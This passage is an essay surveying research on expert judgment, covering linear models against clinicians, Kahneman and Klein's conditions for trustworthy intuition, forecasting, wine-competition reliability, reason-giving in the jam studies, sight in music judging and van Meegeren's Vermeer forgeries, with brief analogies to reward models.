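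The experts' average of .17 is almost exactly the break-even point for the invented judge above. Their other averages were G = .68, Rₑ = .74 and Rₛ = .83, so the equation gives about .48 for the expert and .50 for the expert's model. The averages for novices give .54 and .67. These figures are rough, because multiplying averages isn't the same as averaging products. The two groups also worked on different tasks, so the novices' higher scores don't mean that they judged better. But the figures suggest that a model improves greatly on a novice and barely at all on an expert. In Karelaia and Hogarth's own regressions, the gains from modelling were also smaller when judges had expertise or a chance to learn the task. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein later asked when people learn anything useful from experience.

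These averages have other weaknesses. Most of the papers reported only group means, which hide any exceptional judge. The abstract of *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* also faults earlier reviews for not correcting for measurement error and for outcomes forced into two categories. A diagnosis of either psychotic or neurotic is such an outcome, and it limits how high any correlation with the ratings can go, though it limits the clinician and the model alike.

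### Equal weights and random weights

If a model outperforms clinicians because it is consistent, its exact weights may not matter much. Dawes (1979), in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, distinguished proper linear models, whose weights are chosen to predict the outcome as well as possible, from improper ones, whose weights come from somewhere else. A model copied from a clinician is improper, as is one that puts all the cues on a common scale and adds them with equal weights.

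Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had gone further in 1974 by drawing the weights at random. They kept only the direction of each cue, so a higher test score, for example, always counted in a student's favor. Across five judging tasks, random weights on average matched or beat the human judges.

Changing a formula's weights rarely changes the order of the applicants by much, as long as nobody reverses a sign. Suppose an admissions tutor has three scores for each applicant, and each pair of scores correlates at .5. One formula weights the scores equally, and another gives them weights of 3, 2 and 1. The two totals correlate at .98, because an applicant who does well on one score tends to do well on the others. Even if the three scores were unrelated, the totals would correlate at .93. People still have to choose the cues and know which direction counts as good, and in these studies they had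 already done so.

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested the idea on 847 candidates for management jobs, in one sample from a financial company and two from a food retailer. Psychologists with doctorates watched the candidates in interviews, group discussions and exercises, and saw their results on personality and ability tests. They rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then gave an overall rating of how well the candidate fitted the job. Yu and Kuncel compared how well that overall rating and several ways of adding up the seven ratings predicted supervisors' later ratings of job performance.

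For the random models, they drew seven positive weights, applied them to every candidate, and repeated this 10,000 times. They also ran a version that drew new weights for each candidate, to imitate a judge with no fixed policy.

| Correlation with later job performance | Financial company (231 candidates) | Retailer, first sample (195) | Retailer, second sample (421) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall rating | .17 | .16 | .13 |
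| Equal weights | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Random weights, same for everyone (average) | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| New random weights for each candidate (average) | .09 | .16 | .12 |
| Best-fitting weights | .25 | .40 | .30 |

Fixed random weights beat the psychologists in 77% of runs at the financial company and in every run in both retail samples. The psychologists usually beat weights that changed from one candidate to the next, so they were somewhat consistent in how they weighed the information, but in the retail samples their average advantage over these changing weights was only .01 or less. The figures for best-fitting weights are somewhat inflated because Yu and Kuncel fitted and tested those weights on the same candidates.

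Yu and Kuncel blame inconsistency, and they are probably partly right. However, between 23 and 30 psychologists had worked on each sample, and each saw only about 8 to 14 candidates, too few to analyze any psychologist separately. Even if each of them had weighed the seven qualities the same way every time, the pooled ratings would still look erratic if some cared most about leadership and others about communication, or if some were more generous. The study therefore can't separate inconsistency within each judge from disagreement between judges. Using a single formula removes both problems for an employer who compares candidates seen by different psychologists.

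### Broken legs, trained eyes and convenient outcomes

Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts with 90% confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. No statistician would have included broken legs in the formula, because they are too rare to show up in the data. In hiring, the equivalent might be evidence that a candidate with excellent scores has falsified his qualifications.

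But people see too many broken legs. Suppose a formula gets 700 of 1,000 cases right, and ten of its errors are true broken legs. A clinician who overrules it in only those ten cases gets 710 right. If he also overrules it in ninety others that merely look exceptional, and the formula was right in 63 of them, he gains 27 cases and loses 63. His total falls to 674, below the formula's 700. Yu and Kuncel make the same argument about hiring. They think a red flag makes such a good story that assessors neglect the rest of the file. Goldberg's study can't show how often people overrule a formula correctly, because his clinicians saw only 11 scores and couldn't have learned about a broken leg.

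A second defense of the clinician is that some cues need a human observer. No formula can use a patient's flat tone of voice until someone has noticed it. Karelaia and Hogarth's figures give this some support. In tasks with more than three cues, judges' average validity was .62 when they had to find the cues themselves and .46 when the experimenter supplied them.

But someone who notices a cue can rate it and leave the adding to a formula. The seven ratings in Yu and Kuncel's study came from psychologists who had watched the candidates. Their observations were useful, but the formulas combined them better than the psychologists did, even though the psychologists may also have had information the formulas lacked, such as résumés and impressions from conversation. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively less well against formulas when the data included a clinical interview,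 where a trained observer should have the advantage. This division of work depends on being able to rate each cue separately. A chick sexer can report that a bead is round, but a critic who can say only that a film works can't supply separate ratings for a formula to combine.

The complaint that researchers choose outcomes because they can measure them is harder to answer. Dawes limits his claim to predicting one number from others, and his example is a graduate student's grades. An admissions committee may care more about who will do original research. If so, a formula can predict grades better than the committee does without being better at choosing the students the committee wants. The outcome in Yu and Kuncel's study was a supervisor's opinion, which could share errors with the seven ratings.

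Even the diagnoses in Goldberg's study were other clinicians' judgments. He marked only three of his seven samples as uncontaminated, which usually means the diagnosticians hadn't seen the test results. The typical clinician's validity was .15 to .20 in those three and .20 to .43 in the other four. In the contaminated samples, clinicians may have scored well partly because they read the profiles the same way the diagnosticians had. The sample of 181 patients in which clinicians beat their models was the largest of the three uncontaminated ones.

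The complaint doesn't show that the committee is good at spotting original researchers, since nobody has measured that either. Bootstrapping needs no measured outcome, because it copies the judges' own standard, but it also copies their mistakes. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, whom Goldberg quotes, warned that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information and weigh it badly, the model will do the same. If every member of the committee gives too much weight to a polished personal statement, the model will too, and more consistently than they did. A reward model is also a model of human judges, so it can inherit their errors in the same way.

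No one can calculate C without outcomes, either. Goldberg recommended bootstrapping only when outcomes are unknown, but he had to test it where they were known. If C is as low on the suicide line as it was for his typical MMPI reader, the model of the psychologist will probably predict better than the psychologist. But if the psychologist hears something in a caller's voice that none of the recorded cues captures, replacing him could lead to deaths, and the center would have no data from which to foresee this.

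## Fire commanders and stock pickers, and when intuition can be trusted

The suicide center in Goldberg's example can't check its psychologist's hunches against what happened to the callers, so it needs another way to decide whether to trust the hunches. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein proposed one in 2009, after careers that had led them toward opposite views of expert intuition.

Kahneman's doubts began in the 1950s, when he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After watching a candidate in field tests and interviewing him, he felt he knew the man and could predict how he would do in training and in combat. The officer school's statistics showed that these assessments had almost no validity, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman called this feeling the illusion of validity, and Meehl's book on clinicians and formulas helped him make sense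 of it. In 1969 he and Amos Tversky asked experts in research methods, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how large a sample various experiments needed. They relied on intuition and got it wrong, although they knew the relevant rules.

Klein came to respect intuition by studying people at work. In 1985 he and two colleagues set out to learn how fire commanders, who direct crews and equipment at a fire, choose between options when they have only seconds. They guessed that a commander would narrow the choice to two options and compare them. But the first chief Klein interviewed told him, "I don't make decisions," according to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*.

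### How a fire commander decides

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers who averaged 23 years' experience. Each officer recounted a difficult incident, and the interviewers then went back through it looking for moments when he could have acted differently. They found 156 such moments in 32 incidents. In 127 of them, the officer had recognized a familiar type of situation and done what that type calls for. He had compared options in only 18, eight of them during a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local crews had seen. In the remaining 11 moments, he had to invent a response. Most of the decisions took less than a minute.

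The researchers called their account the recognition-primed decision model. One of their cases shows each step. A woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging, semi-conscious, from the metal supports of a sign. Two firefighters had climbed out and were holding her arms and legs when their commander arrived.

He first recognized the type of job, which was to secure a victim so that his crew could move her. In the model, a commander who recognizes the type knows what to aim for, what to watch, what to expect next and which actions usually work, and considers the most typical action first. In this case, the most typical action was to use a Kingsley harness, which snaps on quickly. He tested the idea by imagining his crew doing it. The harness straps on from the front, and the woman was face down, so they would have had to turn her over, putting her and themselves in danger. Fastening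 it from behind would have strained her back. He rejected it and considered the next standard device, a Howd strap, which had the same fault. He tried to think of another way to attach the strap, but found none simple enough to talk the crew through. Then he remembered the ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It goes on easily from behind and has one buckle, so he ordered it brought out. All this took less than a minute, and he never compared two devices.

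The belt was made for a sturdy firefighter in a heavy coat, and the woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a ladder crew below. The commander realized afterward that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. A person who takes the first option that seems workable acts quickly but may miss a better one outside his usual repertoire.

In another case, an officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was growing very hot and oddly quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues infer that he had noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not fit the pattern of an ordinary house fire.

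These interviews are better evidence of how commanders decide than of how well they decide. The researchers say they studied the decision process, not its correctness, and they did not formally check whether two people would classify a decision the same way. They also relied on officers' memories of incidents the officers had helped choose, and an officer is more likely to remember an evacuation that preceded a collapse than one that turned out to be unnecessary.

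Klein's colleagues later studied nurses in neonatal intensive care. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Miletello, 1995) describes a bowel disease that kills 20% to 40% of the infants who get it. Its early signs are easy to mistake for an immature digestive system, and a sign that means little alone may be a warning when it appears with others. Kahneman and Klein recount research in which some nurses detected life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't explain how. Interviewers took them through particular cases and drew out a list of cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the list, which became the basis of a training program. Kahneman and Klein don't report how often the nurses suspected infections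 that weren't there, and early detection alone doesn't show that their judgments were accurate.

### The two conditions

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, expected to disagree and found that they mostly didn't. They both accepted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings up something from memory. If that is right, a skilled intuition requires something to recognize and a chance to learn to recognize it. They therefore set two conditions:

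- The environment must be regular, which means that cues the expert can observe have a stable relationship to what happens next or to what would work. He needn't be able to name the cues.
- The expert must have had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is quick and clear.

A regular environment can still involve chance. A good poker player loses many hands, but the better bet wins more often over time, so he can learn to recognize it. A chick sexer's environment easily meets both conditions, and in their view a nurse's and a fire commander's do too, at least for ordinary fires. But a commander has had no chance to learn what a skyscraper fire looks like when the heat shielding on the building's steel is unexpectedly damaged.

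The conditions also suggest why formulas outperformed Meehl's clinicians. Kahneman and Klein think people usually find strong, simple cues if they get enough practice and honest feedback. In the tasks where formulas did better, the cues were mostly weak, and a formula can detect such cues and apply them consistently when a person can't.

Neither author would accept an expert's confidence as a substitute for these conditions. An intuition usually comes to mind as a single answer, and the expert can't tell whether it came from long experience or from a shortcut. Confidence depends heavily on how consistent the evidence is, even when it is flimsy and repetitive. An interviewer who notices a candidate's firm handshake, steady voice and direct gaze may think he has three signs of leadership, when all three come from the candidate's ease with strangers. The officer in the burning house was good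 at noticing that something was wrong with the fire, but not at identifying why he thought so. An employer deciding whether to trust an expert should therefore ask about the expert's environment and training, not how sure he feels.

Klein pointed out that the experts he studied seemed less prone to overconfidence. Weather forecasters and engineers, for instance, tend to refuse questions outside their field. He and Kahneman attribute this caution to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error, so it is probably weakest in the professions where outsiders most need to know whom to trust.

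Kahneman and Klein continued to disagree about how often professionals' intuitions fail and what standard to judge experts by. Researchers in Klein's tradition compare an expert with the best people in the field, while those in Kahneman's compare the expert with the best formula. An experienced clinician can easily rank among the best clinicians and still do worse than the formula. When employees resist a formula, Kahneman tends to see an obstacle to overcome, whereas Klein sees a reason to doubt the formula. They described their sharpest differences as emotional. Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident experts exposed, and Klein enjoyed stories of bureaucratic procedures going wrong.

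### Stocks and world politics

A stock trader has years of practice and sees new prices every day, so he seems to meet the second condition, but Kahneman and Klein think he fails the first. If public information showed that a stock was about to rise, other buyers would already have bid up the price. This argument is based on how markets work rather than on traders' measured results, but it explains how a financial analyst can be good at judging whether a company will prosper and have no skill at judging whether its shares are cheap. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think most expertise is like it. *An Introduction to the Second Edition of the Cambridge Handbook of Expertise* mentions that some experts recommend buying a stock while others recommend selling it, which limits how accurate they can be as a group.

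Some fund managers will still look skilled by chance. If 1,000 of them each have an even chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 will beat it five years in a row. Each will have a long record of success and a theory to explain it.

The political scientist Philip Tetlock tested forecasts about world affairs in a project that ran for almost twenty years. Experts rated how likely each of three outcomes was. In an example from *21 Expert Political judgment*, an online summary of the project, a government could lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. As Kahneman and Klein read Tetlock's 2005 book, his experts forecast long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the environment because the experts failed so consistently. They note that history would have been very different if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler,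 Stalin and Mao had been female, and that nobody could have known how. They conclude that long-range political forecasting offers almost no regularities to learn from.

Tetlock's own conclusion is less bleak. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, agree that specialists in the original study struggled to outperform experts from other fields, but deny that the study showed specialists were no better than chance. They also scored 25-year forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, now that the 25 years had passed. The score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

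Specialists had an average error score of .034 when they forecast which countries would openly become nuclear powers over 5, 10 and 25 years, compared with .057 for other forecasters. Specialists had no reliable advantage in forecasting which countries would break up or have their borders changed, averaging .097 to the others' .092. Both groups did better on borders than a formula that gave every case the true overall rate of change, so border changes were partly predictable even without specialist knowledge.

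The claim that there is "nothing to learn" therefore looks too strong for slow-moving political questions, though the evidence is thin. Only three countries on the nuclear list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed status, and there were only four specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues wrote that, given the study's flaws, it was surprising they had found anything worth reporting.

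### Good and bad places to learn

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already suggested that researchers disagreed about experts because they studied different ones. Decision researchers mostly studied people who judge human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive researchers studied people in static fields such as physics. Kahneman and Klein give his lists of professions:

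| Evidence on performance | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

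Most of the professions in the second row have to predict what people will do. Shanteau thought experts judge better when the thing being judged doesn't change, outcomes are predictable, and they get practice and good feedback. An essay or a painting doesn't change, which gives its judge an advantage over an admissions officer, but the need for good feedback is harder to meet.

Even plentiful feedback can mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind if its feedback is accurate and plentiful, and wicked if the feedback is poor, misleading or missing. His best-known example of a wicked environment involves a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms appeared. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, and his diagnoses always proved right because his hands carried the infection from one patient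 to the next.

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) defines a learning environment as kind if the cases a person learns from match those he later has to judge, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. Suppose a personnel manager hires only applicants who score above 10 on a test. She never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. If she also gives the people she hires excellent mentors, they will do well partly because of the mentors, and she will credit the test. Hiring more people won't correct her mistake, because each new group has the same bias. A stock trader has a different problem, since the prices he sees are accurate but contain little he can use.

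### When the feedback comes from other judges

A commander who misreads a fire may see the floor collapse, whatever his colleagues think of his judgment. After marking an essay, an examiner sees no comparable result and learns only what other examiners thought.

Researchers in Klein's tradition also usually identify experts by asking their colleagues. Kahneman and Klein accept this if there is evidence that the colleagues' consensus reflects something objective. Firefighters who say that a fire would not have spread so far under another captain have at least seen how much of the building burned, whereas examiners who admire a colleague's judgment have seen only other judgments. The handbook introduction cites Shanteau's suggestion that someone without a proven record may pass as an expert by adopting the right image.

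Suppose a panel picks the better of two essays 70% of the time, and a trainee picks it 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, she agrees with the panel on 62% of pairs. Her supervisors tell her she is wrong whenever she differs from the panel, and after a year she agrees with it 95% of the time. If her remaining disagreements fall at random, she is now right on only 68% of pairs. Everyone can see that she agrees with the panel more often, but not that her accuracy has fallen. The same training would have helped a trainee who started out worse than the panel, but it could not have taught her to recognize the panel's mistakes.

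The panel's preferences were regular enough to learn, and her feedback was quick, clear and plentiful, so she met both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for predicting the panel. If the panel favors long essays, she will have learned to favor them too, and longer essays will seem better to her.

A later success isn't always an independent check on a judgment. If a publisher's editor thinks a novel is outstanding, she gives it a large advertising budget, and its sales then seem to prove her right. She never finds out how the novels she rejected would have sold. Her position is like the personnel manager's, and a little like the typhoid doctor's.

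All this assumes that one essay is better than another whatever the panel thinks. That seems wrong for some standards. Whether a phrase is natural English depends on what competent speakers accept, and it is hard to see how they could all be mistaken. David Hume argued similarly that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of good critics. On this view, the panel was right by definition, so the trainee improved from 62% to 95% rather than getting worse.

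Kahneman and Klein discuss a test that fits this view, although they use it to make a point about creativity. The Remote Associates Test asks for a word that goes with three others, such as "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people quickly think of "sky", but everyone accepts it when they hear it. They count this as a regular environment because people share the associations. A person can be wrong on the test, and some people are much better at it than others, even though only the associations English speakers share make "sky" correct.

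The view doesn't work for every standard. A proof with a hole in it is invalid even while every mathematician accepts it. Essays are harder to classify. If the panel discovered that it had been rewarding length, it would probably want to reconsider some of its verdicts, and it would have no reason to if those verdicts had settled which essays were better.

A defender of the view can reasonably reply that the community's real verdict is the one it would give after learning what had influenced it. But then the verdicts judges actually give can be wrong, even when the judges agree. The view also requires the community to have a verdict, so if equally experienced judges are evenly divided, or reverse themselves when they judge the same item again, a trainee's judgment can't yet be right or wrong.

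## Connoisseurs of wine, music and painting

*Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) is the classic defense of the view that good judges settle what is good. Hume starts from two common opinions that seem to conflict. One is that beauty exists only in the mind of the person who perceives it, so nobody's taste can be wrong. The other is that anyone who ranks John Ogilby, a minor poet, level with Milton is talking nonsense. Hume accepts that beauty is a feeling but thinks some people are better equipped than others to have it.

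He explains the difference with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine. One says it is good except for a slight taste of leather. The other also likes it but tastes iron. People laugh at both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

The kinsmen named different flaws in the wine, and both were right. Hume says their palates would have been just as sensitive if nobody had emptied the cask, but they would have found it harder to convince anyone. He thinks that in literature, general rules drawn from admired works can provide the kind of proof that the key did. A good critic can get a bad one to accept a principle through an example whose effect the bad critic feels, then show that it also applies to a work where he felt nothing.

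The key shows that the kinsmen could detect traces of leather and iron, but not that these made the wine worse, which Hume also needs. A drinker who liked a hint of iron might have tasted it just as clearly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics* points out that Hume never gives a clear example of a rule of taste. The story suggests one, that an aftertaste of iron or leather reduces the pleasure of an otherwise good wine. But someone could believe this rule without enjoying the wine any less.

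### Finding the true judges

Hume lists five marks of a true judge: good sense, delicacy of taste, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Practice matters partly because a florid, superficial beauty can please at first but soon stop pleasing. (Some of that first pleasure may come from processing fluency, the ease with which something is perceived or understood.) For Hume, the joint verdict of such judges is the standard of taste. He asks where to find them and how to tell them from pretenders, and admits that these questions are embarrassing. He answers that whether a person has these qualities is a question of fact, which people can argue about as they do other facts.

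Critics have long accused Hume of arguing in a circle. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, quotes Peter Kivy's version of the charge, in which good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five qualities, and critics with the five qualities are those who approve good works. Two of the qualities, good sense and freedom from prejudice, are easy to identify without judging art, since they show up in a person's reasoning about ordinary facts. Delicacy is harder, because a delicate critic has to notice what is in a poem and also feel the right pleasure or displeasure at it. It is difficult to say which feeling is right without already knowing whether the poem is good.

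Windsor thinks that Hume can escape the circle through the test of time. Hume wrote that Homer had pleased Athens two thousand years earlier and still pleased Paris and London. So one can pick out works that have lasted, work out which features made them please, and then check whether a critic responds to those features elsewhere. None of these steps relies on a critic's verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, more recent commentators tend to see a regress instead of a circle, because someone has to be qualified to judge whether a critic's responses are delicate enough or whether he has made the right comparisons.

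Windsor's defense works only if books last because they please readers. But schools and publishers also decide which old books people read, and they listen to critics. The test also cannot help someone judge this year's wines.

Even Hume's true judges wouldn't always agree. He thought a man might reasonably prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that nobody could settle such differences. But changes in taste over a lifetime don't justify a judge changing his mind about the same wine during a single tasting.

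### The same wine three times

Robert Hodgson, a retired professor who owned a small winery, tested the reliability of wine judges at the California State Fair. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports results from 2005 to 2008, with 65 to 70 judges tested each year. Each panel of four judges received a flight of 30 wines. The judges did not know that three of the glasses came from the same bottle.

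About 10% of the judges scored the three glasses within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. Leonard Mlodinow described the results in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2009. He wrote that a judge's scores for one wine typically varied by four points in either direction on a scale from 80 to 100, so a wine that got 91 at one tasting would often get 87 or 95 at another.

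The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked. Perhaps faults such as vinegar, or the leather and the iron, are easier to recognize than merits.

Some judges would look consistent by luck, and Hodgson told the *Guardian* in 2013 that those who were consistent one year were ordinary the next. If so, a competition can't fix inconsistency by keeping last year's best judges. In *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?* (Hodgson, 2009), he proposed a minimum standard using Cohen's weighted kappa, which is 0 when a judge's repeated scores for the same wines agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Large changes in score lower it more than small ones. He suggested that an expert should reach 0.7. Fewer than 30% of the judges in his own study and in an earlier one by Richard Gawel and Peter Godden would have qualified.

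These results don't show that the judges lacked skill. Tasting thirty wines in a row would tire anyone's palate, and a wine may taste thin after a heavy one and rich after a light one, the contrast effect Thurstone described. The judges also gave scores, so the study can't show how well they would have chosen the better of two glasses. But shoppers who see a medal on a bottle are relying on judgments made under these conditions.

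Panels at different wine competitions hardly agreed, even though a panel should be more consistent than its members because some of their errors cancel. Hodgson (2009), in *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, looked at 2,440 wines that were each entered in more than three competitions. Gold medals went to 47% of them, but 84% of those gold-medal winners also won no award at another competition. Winning gold at one competition was statistically independent of winning it at another.

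A producer can enter a wine in several competitions, print a gold medal on the label and leave out the other results. If every competition gave gold to a random tenth of its entries, a wine entered in six would have a 47% chance of winning at least one gold medal.

### Giving reasons for liking jam

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found that people judged jams less well when they had to explain what they liked or disliked about them. The study used 49 college students and five strawberry jams, which trained tasters had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th for *Consumer Reports*. After tasting all five, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the other half wrote about why they had chosen their major. Everyone then rated the jams.

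The researchers correlated each student's ranking with the experts'. A student who matched the experts' order would score 1, and one who swapped only the best jam with the worst would score −.6. Students who had written about their majors averaged .55, while those who had analyzed the jams averaged .11.

Wilson and Schooler think people asked for reasons pick ones that are easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and then adjust their liking to fit. A second study, in which 243 students chose college courses, gave a similar result and suggested another way analysis can harm judgment. Students who had to evaluate every attribute of every course distinguished less between good and bad courses, and their choices also moved away from expert opinion.

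In The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, Ben Newell and David Shanks argue that people have drawn overly strong conclusions from the jam study. Most of the students gave their reasons from memory after tasting all five jams, so they may have mixed up the tastes. In an early version, five students gave reasons for each jam right after tasting it, and they agreed more with the experts. Newell and Shanks concede that five people are too few to prove anything. They also note that the students' reasons matched their ratings closely, perhaps because the students expected the experimenters to check.

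A larger repeat of the jam study would help to settle this. No large direct replication seems to have been published, although JoVE, which publishes filmed laboratory procedures, explains how to run one and advises researchers to calculate the sample size they need beforehand. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, tested the idea on other tasks and found that giving reasons hurt performance when the task called for intuition and helped when it called for analysis.

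Another objection is that the students could reasonably have different tastes from *Consumer Reports*. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) addressed this by using people's own later satisfaction as the test. Students chose a poster to take home, some after analyzing the reasons for their preferences. When the researchers telephoned a few weeks later, those who had analyzed their reasons were less happy with their posters.

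The reasons people give may also have little to do with their choice. In *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), Lars Hall and colleagues asked supermarket shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, then to sample their choice again and explain it. The researchers had secretly switched the containers, so the shoppers were sampling the one they had turned down. The shoppers noticed at most a third of the switches. When they missed a switch, they gave reasons for preferring the jam or tea they had rejected.

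Giving reasons may mislead experts less. Mind Hacks' *when giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013) says that it doesn't distort their feelings in the same way, because their intuitions and explicit reasoning agree. Training may give tasters words for the flavors that matter, whereas an untrained student may like a jam for its aroma but be able to describe only its lumps.

### Music competitions with the sound off

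Chia-Jung Tsay, a psychologist who trained as a concert pianist, tested whether people judge music by its sound. For *Sight over sound in the judgment of music performance* (2013), she gave people six-second clips of the top three finalists in ten international classical competitions and asked them to pick each winner. Random guesses would be right a third of the time.

Most of her participants, including 96% of the professional musicians, said that sound would matter most. Yet novices picked the winner 52.5% of the time from silent video and only 25.5% from sound alone. The professionals did no better, picking the winner 47% of the time from silent video, about 26% from sound and about 30% from both together. Those given both saw the same video as the silent-video group, so hearing the sound must have made them less likely to pick the winner.

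"Winner" means the performer the jury chose, and the jurors could see the stage. Silent video may predict their verdicts because what they saw influenced them. Or pianists who play with more conviction may also move with more conviction, so that their movements correlate with how well they play. Tsay's results fit both explanations. Separating them would require testing whether the silent clips also predict the verdicts of jurors who only listened.

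The clips also put listeners at a disadvantage. The finalists were all excellent, and six seconds of a sonata contain little of what distinguishes one excellent performance from another, but a viewer can see almost at once how a pianist carries herself. The participants also all judged the same ten competitions, so a few unusual winners could have had a large effect however many people took part.

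Later tests have given mixed results. Tsay extended the finding to ensembles in *The vision heuristic* (2014), but Jonathan Wilbiks and Sung Min Yi (2022) failed to replicate that study with musical novices. Samuel Mehr, Daniel Scannell and Ellen Winner (2018) reproduced the original effect but argued that it supports only limited conclusions. Gakuto Chiba and colleagues (2023) used competitions for piano and the Tsugaru shamisen, a Japanese lute, and found that the relative importance of sight and sound depended on how much the performers differed in quality. It therefore seems safer to conclude that appearance can predict a close decision between finalists than that musicians judge mainly by sight.

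### A Vermeer made for Abraham Bredius

Unlike the pianists in Tsay's clips, Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter who sold forged old masters, was trying to fool his judges, and he could study them beforehand.

In 1937 a lawyer acting for Han van Meegeren took a painting of Christ at supper in Emmaus to Abraham Bredius in Monaco. Bredius was in his eighties, had directed the Mauritshuis museum in The Hague, and was among the most respected authorities on Dutch painting. The lawyer said the painting belonged to a family who wanted to stay anonymous. That November, Bredius announced it in *The Burlington Magazine* as a new Vermeer, and was inclined to call it Vermeer's masterpiece. The following year the Boijmans museum in Rotterdam bought it for more than 500,000 guilders.

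Scholars knew of only a few dozen Vermeers, mostly quiet domestic scenes. One early picture, *Christ in the House of Martha and Mary*, which had turned up around 1901, was large, biblical and Italian in manner. It made people wonder whether Vermeer had painted others like it and whether he had learned from Caravaggio. Van Meegeren, who could read these speculations, painted a large biblical scene with a composition borrowed from Caravaggio. The picture looked like confirmation to a scholar who hoped to find a missing phase of Vermeer's career.

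He prepared for physical tests as well. Oil paint takes decades to harden fully, and an examiner could detect a recent picture by rubbing it with alcohol, which softens new paint. A false Frans Hals that he had probably helped to make had failed this kind of test in the 1920s. For the Emmaus he took a seventeenth-century canvas, removed most of the old picture, and used pigments that Vermeer would have had. He mixed these with a synthetic resin and baked the canvas to harden the paint. Then he rolled the canvas to produce cracks and worked dark ink into them to imitate old dirt.

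After his exposure, van Meegeren said he had wanted revenge on critics who had dismissed his paintings. Jonathan Lopez, in *The Man Who Made Vermeers* (2008), shows that van Meegeren had been forging for profit since the 1920s. His account of how he chose his subject and his victim therefore deserves some suspicion, but the picture fit what scholars were hoping for whether or not that account is true.

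An agent of the art dealer Joseph Duveen saw the picture in 1937 and cabled New York that it was a rotten fake. But the cable was private, unlike Bredius's article, and a seller needs only one famous expert's approval. Van Meegeren could ignore the verdicts against him, like the winery with six entries.

Bredius had learned to recognize Vermeers by comparing them with pictures by other seventeenth-century painters and with ordinary copies. The features he relied on were good evidence among those pictures, because nobody had put them there to persuade him. Bredius's skill may have been as good as ever when he judged van Meegeren's forgery, but van Meegeren had deliberately included those features, so they were no longer good evidence that Vermeer had painted it. Something similar happens in machine learning when a system finds outputs that a reward model scores highly but people don't like,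 which engineers call over-optimization.

### Why the forgeries later looked obvious

Van Meegeren then sold several more biblical Vermeers, most of them clumsier than the first. One reached Hermann Göring, and after the war the Dutch authorities traced it to van Meegeren and arrested him for selling a national treasure to the enemy. He confessed that he had painted it, and painted another under guard to prove it. A commission led by the Belgian chemist Paul Coremans found synthetic resin in the paint, and a court convicted him of fraud in 1947. People who see the pictures now often wonder how they could have fooled anyone.

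The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that an expert decides whether a picture is a Vermeer by comparing it with pictures already accepted as Vermeers. Once the forged Emmaus was accepted, it became one of those pictures, and later forgeries had only to resemble it.

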